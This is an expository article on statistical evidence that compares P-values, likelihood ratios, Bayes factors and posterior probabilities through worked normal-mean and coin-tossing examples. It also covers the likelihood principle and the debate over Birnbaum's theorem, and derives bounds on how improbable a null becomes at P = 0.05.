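# Bayesian and likelihood-ratio standards of statistical evidence and their disputed conflict with P-values

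## Four ways to measure the evidence in one data set

Statistical evidence is what a set of data indicates about a hypothesis concerning the process that produced the data. Researchers in most sciences report it through a significance test. They state a null hypothesis, e.g., that a treatment has no effect, and calculate a P-value, which is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model are true. The British statistician Ronald Fisher popularized the practice with a 1925 textbook. In 1935 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published the beginnings of a different method, which compares how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses and then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

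A P-value may fall below the usual threshold for rejecting a null hypothesis even when a Bayesian calculation from the same data makes that hypothesis slightly more probable than it was before. Many statisticians conclude from such cases that P-values overstate the evidence against null hypotheses. Others blame the assumptions behind the Bayesian calculation, or hold that the two methods measure different things.

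### One sample, four numbers

*Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) gives a simple example. An investigator has 50 independent observations from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, and she wants to test whether its mean is 0. The observations could be the changes in 50 patients measured before and after a treatment, with a mean change of 0 if the treatment does nothing. Her null hypothesis is a point null, meaning that it gives the mean one exact value. The alternative, that the mean is not 0, is composite because it allows many values.

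The standard error of an average measures how much the average varies from sample to sample. For 50 observations, it is the standard deviation of one observation divided by √50, or about 0.141 standard deviations. Suppose the observed average is 0.277 standard deviations above 0, the null value. Dividing 0.277 by 0.141 gives z, the number of standard errors between the estimate and its null value, which is 1.96 here.

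The two-sided P-value is 0.05, which is the probability of a z at least this far from 0 in either direction if the true mean is 0. The calculation uses no rival value of the mean and no judgment about how plausible the null was to begin with. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance on the subject, warns against reading a P-value as the probability that the tested hypothesis is true. A P-value is calculated by assuming the null is true, so it cannot by itself give the probability of the null given the result.

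A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another (for continuous measurements, a ratio of probability densities). For normal data with a known standard deviation, the likelihood ratio of an alternative mean d standard errors above 0 to the null is exp(zd − d²/2). This is largest when d equals z, i.e., when the alternative mean equals the observed average. The maximum is exp(z²/2), or 6.8 for z = 1.96, which means the data are 6.8 times as probable under the best-supported mean as under the null.

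Any other rival mean gives a lower ratio against the null. For a mean of 0.4 standard deviations, the ratio is 4.7. At 0.554 standard deviations, twice the observed average, it is exactly 1, so the data do not discriminate between that mean and 0. At one standard deviation, the ratio is about 69,000 to 1 in favour of the null. An investigator therefore reaches the maximum of 6.8 only by choosing the rival after seeing the data. Berger and Sellke regard such a comparison as almost certain to be strongly biased against the null.

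Investigators usually have no single alternative to the null in mind, so the Bayes factor averages over the possible alternatives. The analyst spreads a prior distribution over the parameter values that the alternative hypothesis allows, averages the probability of the data over that distribution, and divides the average by the probability of the data under the null. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that this calculation integrates over the unknown parameter, whereas the usual likelihood-ratio statistic maximises over it. When both hypotheses are single points, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio.

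For the 50 observations, Berger and Sellke used a normal prior centred on 0 with the same standard deviation as one observation, so the prior carries about as much information as one additional observation would. The Bayes factor against the null is then 0.92. Berger and Sellke report it as 1.09 because they put the null in the numerator. The fall from 6.8 to 0.92 comes from averaging over the prior. Only about a fifth of the prior lies between 0 and 0.554 standard deviations, where the data are more probable than under the null. The rest lies on means that fit the data worse than 0 does, most of them far worse. Berger and Sellke did not try to defend this prior, which resembles one Jeffreys recommended, and they called the choice of its scale especially troubling.

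Kass and Raftery offer rough verbal labels for Bayes factors against a null. A value from 1 to 3 is worth no more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and anything above 150 is very strong. On their scale a ratio of 6.8 would count as positive. A Bayes factor of 0.92 means that the data are slightly more probable under the null than under the alternative, so it falls below the scale.

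The remaining step, to a posterior probability, takes Bayes' theorem. The theorem states that the probability of a hypothesis after the data equals its probability before the data, multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and divided by the overall probability of the data. Write this out once for the alternative and once for the null, and divide one line by the other. The overall probability of the data appears in both lines and cancels, which leaves

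posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds,

where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its competitor. An investigator who begins with even odds has prior odds of 1 against the null. Multiplying by 0.92 gives posterior odds of 0.92, and the null's posterior probability is 1/(1 + 0.92), or 0.52. Even odds on a point null require a spike, a lump of prior probability (here one half) on the value 0 exactly.

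If she had given the null a prior probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the same data would have changed it to 0.91 or 0.11, respectively. The data multiply the prior odds by the same factor whatever the prior, which is why Kass and Raftery identify the evidence with this factor, the Bayes factor. A posterior probability combines the evidence with prior opinion.

| Measure | What the analyst has to supply | Result for the 50 observations |
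|---|---|---|
| P-value | The null and a test statistic | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | The null and one specific alternative, here the best-supported mean | 6.8 to 1 against the null |
| Bayes factor | The null and a prior distribution over the alternative's means | 0.92 against the null |
| Posterior probability | Everything the Bayes factor needs, and a prior probability for the null | 0.52 for the null |

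All four measures assume the same normal model with a known standard deviation, but they differ in what else they require and in how a critic can object to them. In the textbook chapter *Likelihoods*, Lakens distinguishes Fisher's approach, in which the researcher specifies only a null, from that of the "likelihoodists", who specify two models and report how well each accounts for the data relative to the other. The most contentious requirement is the prior. Kass and Raftery call the need for a prior both good and bad, because a prior lets an analyst use outside information about the parameter but is hard to specify when no such information exists.

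### Graded evidence and decision rules

The P-value has been used in two traditions, and only Fisher's treats it as a measure of evidence. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, collect the passages in which Fisher treated a smaller P-value as stronger evidence against the null. He reasoned that either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the hypothesis is false. He applied this reasoning to single experiments and treated the resulting opinion as provisional. He never specified an alternative hypothesis, although he spoke of how "sensitive" an experiment was to departures from the null.

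In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933) began with an old puzzle about stars. Several stars appear close together in the sky, and an astronomer calculates that chance would rarely place them so. Does it follow that they form a real system? The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that any test of this kind could give reliable results. Neyman and Pearson agreed with him about the particular group of stars. They thought no test based on probability theory could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep a person who follows them from being wrong too often in the long run.

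Such a rule has two error rates. In the example, an investigator might decide in advance to reject the null whenever z is 1.96 or more from 0. If the null is true, she will reject it 5% of the time. If the true mean is 0.4 standard deviations, she will fail to reject the null about 19% of the time. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator, and compared it to a court's choice between convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They also used likelihood ratios, but to decide which samples should lead to rejection.

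Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, imagines the three statisticians testing a null mean of 0 with ten normal observations. When z is 2.3, Fisher reports a P-value of 0.021. Jeffreys, using even prior odds and a prior of the shape he preferred, reports a posterior probability of 0.28 for the null. When z is 2.9, the P-value drops to 0.0037 and the posterior probability to 0.11. Neyman, if he fixed a 5% error rate beforehand, reports 5% both times. Fisher and Jeffreys both objected to this insensitivity. It is hard to see how a number that is the same whether z is 2 or 10 could measure the strength of the evidence, though Neyman did not offer it as such a measure. He objected to P-values because they lack the long-run guarantee that a reported error rate should have.

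The two camps were closer in practice than their polemics suggest. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, points out that Fisher recommended 5% as a conventional threshold and printed tables suited to it. Pearson later acknowledged that those tables had helped to suggest the idea of choosing an error rate in advance. Neyman and Pearson recommended no standard level, yet Fisher later attacked them for fixed levels, protesting that no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same level from year to year regardless of circumstances. Lehmann concludes that the two theories are complementary in their main practical aspects. Hubbard and Bayarri, by contrast, consider them incompatible. They argue that textbook writers have merged the two without telling readers, so most users cannot distinguish a P-value, which depends on the data, from an error rate, which the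 investigator sets before seeing the data. Berger similarly complains that people in applied work calculate P-values and then act as if they were error probabilities.

Critics who say that P-values overstate evidence are therefore objecting to Fisher's use of them. Berger and Sellke explicitly assumed that the classical statistician reports a P-value rather than a pre-experimental error rate, because most statisticians prefer P-values as an indication of how strong the evidence is.

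### The dispute over the standard

Berger and Sellke concluded that P-values can be highly misleading as measures of the evidence against a null hypothesis. They anticipated the objection that nobody ever meant 0.05 as an absolute measure of evidence. They replied that people test hypotheses to learn whether the hypotheses are true. They added that one can hardly blame non-specialists for thinking a null very likely wrong when P = 0.05, since Berger and Sellke knew of no elementary textbook that taught otherwise.

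The epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland disputes the claim that P-values overstate evidence. In *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, Greenland (2023) says that a P-value gives a statistic's location in a reference distribution and doesn't itself measure the strength of evidence. He attributes the charge of overstatement to two sources. Users see P = 0.05 as strong evidence merely because 0.05 is the entrenched standard for declaring significance and, too often, for getting published. Some commentators also treat posterior probabilities or likelihood ratios as "gold standards" for measuring evidence, and criticize P-values for departing from them. Those who reject these gold standards reply that a conflict with frequentist testing can result from flaws in the prior or the likelihood model rather than in the frequentist method.

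The 50 observations illustrate the merit of this reply. The posterior probability of 0.52 depends on assigning a prior probability of one half to exactly 0 and on a prior width that Berger and Sellke themselves found awkward to justify. Another analyst could change either assumption and get a different posterior from the same data, while the P-value would stay at 0.05.

But the prior cannot explain all of the discrepancy. The likelihood ratio of 6.8 involves no prior, and it is the largest that any single mean can achieve against the null. It is still well below the odds of 19 to 1 against the null that some readers mistakenly infer from P = 0.05, and averaging over less favourable means would lower it further. If that comparison is misleading, the reason must be the normal likelihood model or the decision to measure evidence by a likelihood ratio.

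The two sides largely agree on how to read a P-value near 0.05 in practice. The American Statistical Association's statement calls such a value, taken alone, only weak evidence against the null, though Wasserstein and Lazar report that its drafters debated the issues behind that wording at some length. Greenland also describes the evidence in P = 0.05 as limited. He disagrees with Berger and Sellke about whether the P-value itself exaggerates the evidence or its readers do, and about what justifies using a likelihood ratio or a posterior probability as the standard of comparison.

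## The case for likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities as the standard

Berger and Sellke judged P-values by comparing them with likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities, so their criticism is only as strong as the reasons for treating those quantities as the standard. Likelihoodists offer reasons that involve no prior. Bayesians accept most of these reasons and add that an investigator ultimately wants to know how probable a hypothesis is.

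### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law of likelihood in 1965, and the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards (1972) and Richard Royall (1997) built theories of evidence on it. As Edwards worded the law (quoted in *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox*), data support one hypothesis better than another, within a statistical model, if the first has the higher likelihood. The likelihood ratio measures how much better. Lew (2013), in *To P or not to P*, repeats Royall's explanation that the better supported hypothesis "did a better job of predicting what happened".

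Suppose an investigator tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. If the chance of heads is θ, any particular sequence with these counts has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³. This is 0.00117 for a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time and 0.00024 for a fair one. The data therefore support the biased coin over the fair coin by a ratio of 4.8.

Likelihoodists argue that improbable data count against a hypothesis only if some other hypothesis made them more probable. A fair coin gives every sequence of 12 tosses the same probability, 1 in 4,096, so improbability alone cannot count against the coin's fairness. A fair coin also has only a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, though no other count would fit a fair coin better. A P-value avoids this problem differently, by including every result at least as extreme as the one observed, which gives 500 heads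 a two-sided P-value of 1. But the investigator has to decide what "extreme" means, and that choice often depends implicitly on a rival hypothesis. An investigator who suspects bias will count heads, while one who suspects that each toss influences the next will count runs.

The law of likelihood requires a definite alternative to the null hypothesis, which limits its use. Greenland quotes the statistician David Cox, who observed that at an early stage of modelling the null may be the only hypothesis anyone has formulated, so the likelihood principle does not apply. For example, an investigator can doubt that coin tosses are independent without having a theory of how they depend on one another. She can still calculate a P-value for the number of runs, but without a second hypothesis, nobody can use a likelihood ratio to show that this P-value overstates the evidence.

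The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a leading critic of the likelihood principle, grants in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) that the principle presupposes an adequate model. She accepts that its supporters can still check their models by examining residuals, the gaps between the observations and what the model predicts.

### The same tosses under two stopping rules

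The investigator with 9 heads and 3 tails might have planned exactly 12 tosses. Her one-sided P-value for a fair coin is then the probability of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Or she might have planned to toss until the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss. Her P-value is then the probability that the third tail takes 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. The same sequence of tosses is therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first.

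The likelihoods under the two plans differ only by a constant factor. With 12 planned tosses, 220 different sequences contain 9 heads and 3 tails, so the probability is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³. If tossing instead stops at the third tail, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves 55 sequences and a probability of 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The factors 220 and 55 cancel in the likelihood ratio for any two values of θ, so the ratio for the three-quarters coin against the fair coin is 4.8 under either plan.

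According to the likelihood principle, data sets with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence about the parameter. These two data sets have proportional likelihood functions, but one P-value is more than twice the other, so anyone who accepts the principle must reject the P-value as a measure of evidence. The P-values differ only because they count results that did not occur, a practice Jeffreys had long objected to.

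Frequentists reply that the plan matters because it affects how often a procedure misleads. Mayo gives a harder case than the coin. An investigator takes normal observations with a known standard deviation and stops as soon as their average is 1.96 standard errors from 0. Suppose she stops at observation 169. Had she fixed the sample size at 169 beforehand, her P-value would be 0.05, and the likelihood function would be the same. But under her stopping rule, she is certain to get a nominally significant result eventually, even if the true mean is 0. Cox considered this example enough to refute the likelihood principle. The standard defence of the principle, *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger, Wolpert and colleagues, 1988), reaches the opposite conclusion. In passages that Mayo quotes, Berger and Wolpert agree that such stopping is a serious error when combined with frequentist measures of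 evidence, but they blame the measures.

### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum gave an argument for the likelihood principle that was meant to commit frequentists to it too. He derived the principle from two others, sufficiency and conditionality, which the philosopher Daniel Steel says were far less controversial at the time.

A 1958 example from Cox shows the appeal of conditionality. A laboratory has two instruments, with standard deviations of 1 and 1,000, and someone flips a fair coin to choose between them. The coin selects the precise instrument, which reads 3. For the hypothesis that the true value is 0, the two-sided P-value is 0.003. The same reading from the imprecise instrument would have given 0.998. Averaging over the coin flip gives about 0.50, which makes no sense for a reading known to have come from the precise instrument. Under the weak conditionality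 principle, the investigator should ignore the instrument she did not use.

A summary of the data is sufficient if, once its value is known, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the parameter. In 12 planned tosses, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of heads and tails gives no further information about θ. Under the sufficiency principle, two results with the same value of a sufficient summary carry the same evidence about the parameter.

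Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, set out the proof in terms of a function Ev, which assigns to each experiment and result the conclusion an investigator draws about the parameter. Their argument can be followed with the two tossing plans. Imagine that a flip of a separate fair coin decides whether the investigator uses plan 1 (12 tosses) or plan 2 (stop at the third tail), and call the whole arrangement the mixture. Given that she gets 9 heads and 3 tails, the probability that she was following plan 1 is 220/(220 + 55), or 0.8, whatever the value of θ. The plan is therefore one of the details that a sufficient summary can leave out. Writing x for the 9 heads and 3 tails, we have

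Ev(plan 1, x) = Ev(mixture, plan 1 and x) = Ev(mixture, plan 2 and x) = Ev(plan 2, x).

The first and last equalities hold by conditionality, and the middle one holds by sufficiency. The same construction works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, so the likelihood principle follows.

Mayo denies that it does. Her objection is easiest to see with P-values. If the investigator analyses the mixture as a single experiment, she averages 0.073 and 0.033 and reports 0.053 whichever plan the coin selected, which makes the middle equality true. If she follows conditionality, she reports 0.073 for plan 1 and 0.033 for plan 2, which makes the outer equalities true. She cannot do both. Mayo concludes that the proof either changes the meaning of an inference from the mixture halfway through or assumes what Birnbaum had to prove, that the two plans never call for different inferences.

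Several statisticians replied that Mayo had changed the premises of Birnbaum's argument. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, holds that her conditionality principle is not Birnbaum's. Bjørnstad (2014), in another discussion of the paper, thinks she misunderstood the proof. Mayo (2014), in *Rejoinder*, answers that she and Dawid use the same definition, and observes that her critics disagree with one another about what the principles mean.

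Peña and Berger trace the problem to the sufficiency principle. On their reading, Mayo applies it to the output of a statistical method, so the calculation for the mixture must give the same number for both results, whereas Birnbaum applied it to the investigator's final conclusion. An investigator who reports 0.073 after one result and 0.033 after the other has drawn different conclusions from two results that share a sufficient summary. She has therefore violated Birnbaum's version of the principle, even if she has followed Mayo's.

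Peña and Berger seem right about the logic. If Ev is a function and the principles constrain its values, the proof is a chain of three equalities. But Mayo's argument shows that a frequentist can respect conditionality and a weaker form of sufficiency without accepting the likelihood principle. Frequentists can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion, but only by giving up one of its premises.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, raises a different objection to the theorem. He treats the principles as relations between experiment-result pairs and finds that the proof needs a further assumption, which makes sufficiency irrelevant and leaves the theorem dependent on a known flaw in conditionality. Peña and Berger reply that the missing step is only transitivity, meaning that if one result is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent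 to the third. Anyone who writes conclusions as values of a function has already accepted this.

A frequentist can also concede Birnbaum's theorem. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger has published a new proof designed to avoid two of the standard responses to Birnbaum's, but he argues in *U-PHIL* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013) that one can accept that two results are evidentially equivalent and still insist on methods with controlled error rates. He therefore urges caution, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, about using such proofs against frequentist methods. This argument defends P-values as parts of a procedure, but it does not help anyone who, like Fisher, wants them to measure evidence.

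Birnbaum abandoned the likelihood principle, as Mayo's rejoinder recounts. By 1968 he considered it plausible only when the parameter has just two possible values, both specified in advance. In 1970 he reported rejecting both the likelihood concept and the proposed ways of formalizing prior information. He later blamed his unqualified version of conditionality for what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He rejected the principle because it permits interpretations of data that are seriously misleading with high probability, not because he had found a mistake in the algebra. In an article published posthumously in 1977, he required that a concept of evidence rarely yield "strong evidence" for one hypothesis against another when the second is true, and yield it much more often when the first is true.

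### How often a likelihood ratio misleads

For two hypotheses fixed in advance, likelihood ratios meet the first part of Birnbaum's requirement automatically. Suppose that a true hypothesis gives data x the probability p₀(x) and a false rival gives them p₁(x). Both are simple hypotheses, meaning that each assigns a definite probability to every possible data set. Let A be the collection of data sets for which the rival wins by at least k to 1, so that p₁(x) ≥ k·p₀(x). Then the probability of getting such data is

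P₀(A) = Σ p₀(x) ≤ (1/k) Σ p₁(x) ≤ 1/k,

where both sums run over A. The first inequality is the definition of A rearranged, and the second holds because the rival's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A true hypothesis thus loses to a fixed rival by 20 to 1 at most 5% of the time. With normal data, a known standard deviation and a fixed sample size, the chance is below 1% wherever the rival mean lies.

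Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, derive the bound from the fact that the likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 when the null is true. A non-negative quantity that averages 1 has a probability of at most 1/k of being k or more. They also cite Jean Ville's 1939 result, which extends the bound to an investigator who checks the ratio after every observation and stops whenever she likes. The reasoning above also covers this case. No sequence at which the ratio first reaches k is the beginning of another such sequence, so the rival's probabilities for these sequences add up to at most 1. The true hypothesis gives each sequence at most 1/k of the probability the rival gives it, so its probabilities for them add up to at most 1/k.

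Ville's result answers much of the worry about sampling to a foregone conclusion. When the null is true, an investigator who keeps sampling will eventually reach z = 1.96, but she may never reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a rival she named at the start. If that rival is a mean 0.4 standard deviations above 0 and she stops at observation 169 with z = 1.96, the likelihood ratio favours the null by about 28 to 1. The same protection applies to a Bayes factor against a point null if the prior over the alternative's means is fixed in advance and adds up to 1, because averaging over that prior gives a single probability distribution for the data that can replace p₁ in the proof.

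The protection disappears if she picks the rival after seeing the data. The proof would then have to replace p₁(x) with the highest probability that any permitted rival gives to x. The rival that gives the highest probability can differ between data sets, so these maxima can add up to more than 1. If they add up to C, the same steps give a bound of only C/k.

The more freedom the investigator has, the more often the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting alternative will strongly favor it over a true null. With one normal average and a fixed sample size, a ratio of 20 or more requires a z of at least 2.45 in either direction, which happens only 1.4% of the time under the null. If she instead measures ten independent outcomes and uses the best-fitting mean for each, the ratio is exp(S/2), where S is the sum of the ten squared z values. A ratio of 20 then requires an S of only 6.0. Because S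 averages 10 when every true mean is 0, she will get a ratio of 20 or more about 82% of the time under the null. Optional stopping has a similar effect even with one mean, because z will eventually pass any threshold if she keeps collecting data. She can stop when z reaches 3, for example, and report a ratio of 90 for the best-fitting mean.

Bayesians can lose the protection too. If an analyst spreads her prior evenly over the whole number line, with no spike at 0, her 95% posterior interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the sample average. If she keeps sampling until that interval excludes 0, she is certain to succeed eventually, even when the true mean is 0.

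### Trick decks and composite hypotheses

Royall discussed an extreme case of a rival hypothesis tailored to the data. Someone shuffles a deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of this result is 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal. By the law of likelihood, the card supports the trick deck over a normal one by a factor of 52. Any other card would have supported a matching trick deck by the same factor.

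Royall did not see this as a problem. He held that the card does favour that trick deck over a normal one, but that a person who began by thinking the trick deck very improbable should still think so. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Mayo (2014) objects to this appeal to prior beliefs, which likelihoodists were not supposed to need when assessing evidence.

The Bayesian calculation supports Royall's conclusion and adds the prior probabilities that his law leaves out. Suppose the normal deck has a prior probability of 99% and the 52 possible trick decks share the other 1% equally. Drawing the ace of diamonds rules out 51 of the trick decks and multiplies the odds of the remaining one against the normal deck by 52. That increase exactly offsets the deck's having started with only 1/52 of the 1%, so the probability that the deck is a trick deck of some kind is still 1%. The ratio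 of 52 correctly compares two particular decks, and it misleads only if it is taken as evidence for trick decks in general.

Hacking mentioned a related counterexample, a variant of one of Birnbaum's, when he gave up likelihood-based inference. In his 1972 review of Edwards's book, he declined to treat a log-likelihood as an objective measure of anything. Lew (2015), who quotes the review in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, denies that the principle commits anyone to such "sure thing" hypotheses. Edwards's restriction to a single statistical model also helps, because an analyst may exclude the hypothesis that the deck was made to match the card. The restriction does not help with the ten outcomes above, where every rival hypothesis tailored to an outcome belongs to the model.

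The law of likelihood does not cover composite hypotheses, such as "the deck is a trick deck" or "the coin favours heads". The hypothesis about the coin includes every probability of heads, θ, above one half, so it gives 9 heads and 3 tails no definite probability. An analyst can use the best-fitting value, θ = 0.75, and get a likelihood ratio of 4.8 relative to a fair coin. Or she can average over θ using a prior. A prior spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 gives a Bayes factor of 2.7, and another prior would give a different value.

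Many likelihoodists do neither and report the whole likelihood function instead. Lew's earlier paper does this for a t-test comparing two groups of ten. Data that give a two-sided P-value of 0.01 support a true difference of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no difference, and a difference of 2 standard deviations about six times as strongly. Lew thinks P-values are useful and argues that each one conveys evidence by identifying a likelihood function. The function shows the relative support for every effect size, but it doesn't give a single number for how strongly the data favour an effect of some size over no effect. To get that number, a reader has to decide how much weight to give each effect size.

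### The Bayesian argument

Bayesians say that the weights are a prior, and that an investigator needs a prior anyway to learn how probable her hypothesis is. If she gives a prior probability of one half to the coin being fair and spreads the other half evenly between θ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 1/(1 + 2.7), or 0.27, under both tossing plans.

Bayes' theorem uses the data only through the likelihood, so a Bayesian whose prior does not depend on the plan obeys the likelihood principle without needing Birnbaum's argument. The Bayesian statistician L. J. Savage made this point in 1962. Evans, in his discussion of Mayo's paper (2014), likewise considers conditional probability a far more important principle than the ones Birnbaum used.

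Some Bayesians use priors that depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys devised a rule for deriving a prior from the sampling model when an analyst has no particular opinion about the parameter. For 12 planned tosses it gives a prior proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), and for tossing until the third tail it gives θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1). After 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior means are 0.73 and 0.76. The difference is small, but it violates the likelihood principle, and Peña and Berger list priors of this general kind, along with P-values, among the procedures that do so. A Bayesian who uses an automatic prior of this sort therefore cannot also insist on the principle.

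*Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, a dialogue for general readers by the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns the many published findings that other researchers have failed to reproduce. Through a character called the Bayesian, Yudkowsky proposes that journals replace P-values with raw data and likelihood functions. He does not want posteriors in scientific papers, because an experimenter cannot know all the other relevant evidence. Readers can supply their own priors and multiply the likelihood ratios from independent studies, so that ratios of 4 and 9 for one hypothesis over another combine to 36.

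Yudkowsky also claims that researchers cannot manipulate likelihoods as they do P-values. He reports a simulation in which a friend tossed a fair coin up to 300 times and checked after each toss whether the data favoured a 55% chance of heads over a 50% chance by 20 to 1. That happened at some point in 1.4% of runs, well below the 5% limit given by Ville's inequality. He also cites a theorem that a Bayesian's posterior probability equals her prior when averaged over all possible results, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. No experiment can therefore be relied on to shift her belief in a chosen direction.

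The theorem applies to a reader who accounts for how the data reached her. It does not protect one who sees only the studies that came out well, or only the best-fitting of many rival hypotheses. Yudkowsky's main example has this second weakness. He compares a fair coin with one that lands heads five-sixths of the time, after five heads and a tail, and gets a likelihood ratio of 4.3 to 1 in favor of the biased coin. Five-sixths is exactly the observed proportion, so no other fixed chance of heads could have done better. His Bayesian does discuss a coin rigged to produce one exact sequence of 20 tosses, which beats a fair coin by about a million to one, and dismisses it because a hypothesis that specific deserves a prior penalty at least as large. That reason is sound, but it depends on a prior, which his proposal would leave out of the paper.

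## How a P-value of 0.05 can leave the null quite probable

A sceptic can blame the posterior probability of 0.52 for the 50 observations on the investigator's prior. Bayesians can reply without defending any particular prior by calculating how improbable the null becomes under the prior least favourable to it.

### The Bayes factor under a normal prior

If the true mean lies δ standard errors from the null value, z has a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation 1. Under the null, δ is 0. If the analyst gives δ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation v under the alternative, then z is the sum of δ and the sampling error. These are independent and normal, so their variances add, and z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + v².

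The Bayes factor against the null, B, is the density of this wider distribution at the observed z divided by the density of the null's distribution at the same point. After cancelling common terms, we have

B = (1 + v²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × v²/(1 + v²)].

In the example, the prior has the same standard deviation as one observation, or √50 standard errors. So v² is 50, and B = 0.140 × 6.57 = 0.92, as before.

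As the prior widens, the exponential factor rises towards exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 here, but the first factor shrinks towards 0 because more and more of the prior lies on means that the data contradict. A very narrow prior does not hurt the null either, since the alternative then predicts almost the same data as the null and B is close to 1. The worst width for the null lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to v² to zero gives 1 + v² = z², and therefore

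largest B = exp(z²/2)/(z√e).

For z = 1.96, the v least favourable to the null is about 1.7 standard errors. With 50 observations, that is 0.24 standard deviations of one observation, or about a quarter of the width Berger and Sellke used. The largest Bayes factor is 2.1, which lowers the null's probability from 0.5 to 0.321. The formula applies only if z is above 1. For a smaller z, every prior of this kind gives a Bayes factor below 1, so the data favour the null.

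### Choosing the worst prior for the null

In *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (1987), Berger and Delampady credit L. J. Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman with the idea of looking for such limits. In a 1963 article for psychologists, Edwards, Lindman and Savage derived one limit for normal priors and another for all priors. Berger and Sellke added two classes of priors between these extremes.

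In each case the null has a prior probability of one half. The other half is assigned to whichever prior in the class gives the largest Bayes factor against the null, and this largest value is the Bayes factor bound for the class. Because the prior odds are even, the bound also determines the lowest posterior probability of the null for any prior in the class.

In the first case, the sceptic may use any prior. The prior least favourable to the null puts all its probability on the observed average, because an average of likelihood ratios cannot exceed the largest of them. The bound is again the maximum likelihood ratio, exp(z²/2) or 6.8, so the null's posterior probability is at least 0.128.

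A symmetric prior treats effects of the same size in opposite directions as equally probable. Every such prior is a mixture of pairs of points, one k standard errors above the null value and one k below, so none can give stronger evidence against the null than the best single pair. Only one point of that pair can match the data. The other takes up half of the prior's probability and predicts the data very badly, which cuts the bound to about half of exp(z²/2), or 3.4. The corresponding posterior probability of the null is 0.227.

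The sceptic might also agree that a larger effect should never be more probable than a smaller one. The prior then has a single peak, at the null value. Every symmetric single-peaked prior is a mixture of flat priors, each of which spreads its probability evenly from k standard errors below the null value to k above. The Bayes factor for one of these flat priors is

B = [Φ(k − z) − Φ(−k − z)]/[2k φ(z)],

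where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x. For z = 1.96, the worst k is about 2.8. The bound is 2.45 and the posterior probability is 0.290.

Each cell of the table below gives the Bayes factor bound, followed by the lowest posterior probability the null can have if its prior probability is one half.

| Priors allowed | Formula for the bound | P = 0.05 (z = 1.960) | P = 0.01 (z = 2.576) | P = 0.001 (z = 3.291) |
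|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | exp(z²/2) | 6.8; 0.128 | 27.6; 0.035 | 225; 0.0044 |
| Symmetric | about ½ exp(z²/2) | 3.4; 0.227 | 13.8; 0.068 | 112; 0.0088 |
| Symmetric and single-peaked | flat-prior formula, with the worst k | 2.45; 0.290 | 8.2; 0.109 | 55; 0.018 |
| Normal, centred on the null | exp(z²/2)/(z√e) | 2.1; 0.321 | 6.5; 0.133 | 41; 0.0235 |

Every posterior probability in the table is higher than the P-value above it. As the P-value falls, the difference shrinks but the ratio grows. For single-peaked priors, the posterior probability is about 6 times the P-value at 0.05 and 18 times at 0.001. Berger and Sellke proved that it always exceeds the P-value multiplied by z². They also found that the bound for single-peaked priors is close to the P-value for a z one unit smaller. They therefore proposed shifting the usual verbal labels, so that a z of 2 counts as mild evidence, 3 as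 significant and 4 as highly significant.

The lowest probability the null can have depends on which class of priors is reasonable. Berger and Sellke favoured the symmetric single-peaked priors because any other kind singles out particular non-null values. This requirement is fair for an investigator with no theory about the effect, but one whose theory predicted an effect of about two standard errors in the observed direction could justifiably claim a Bayes factor close to 6.8.

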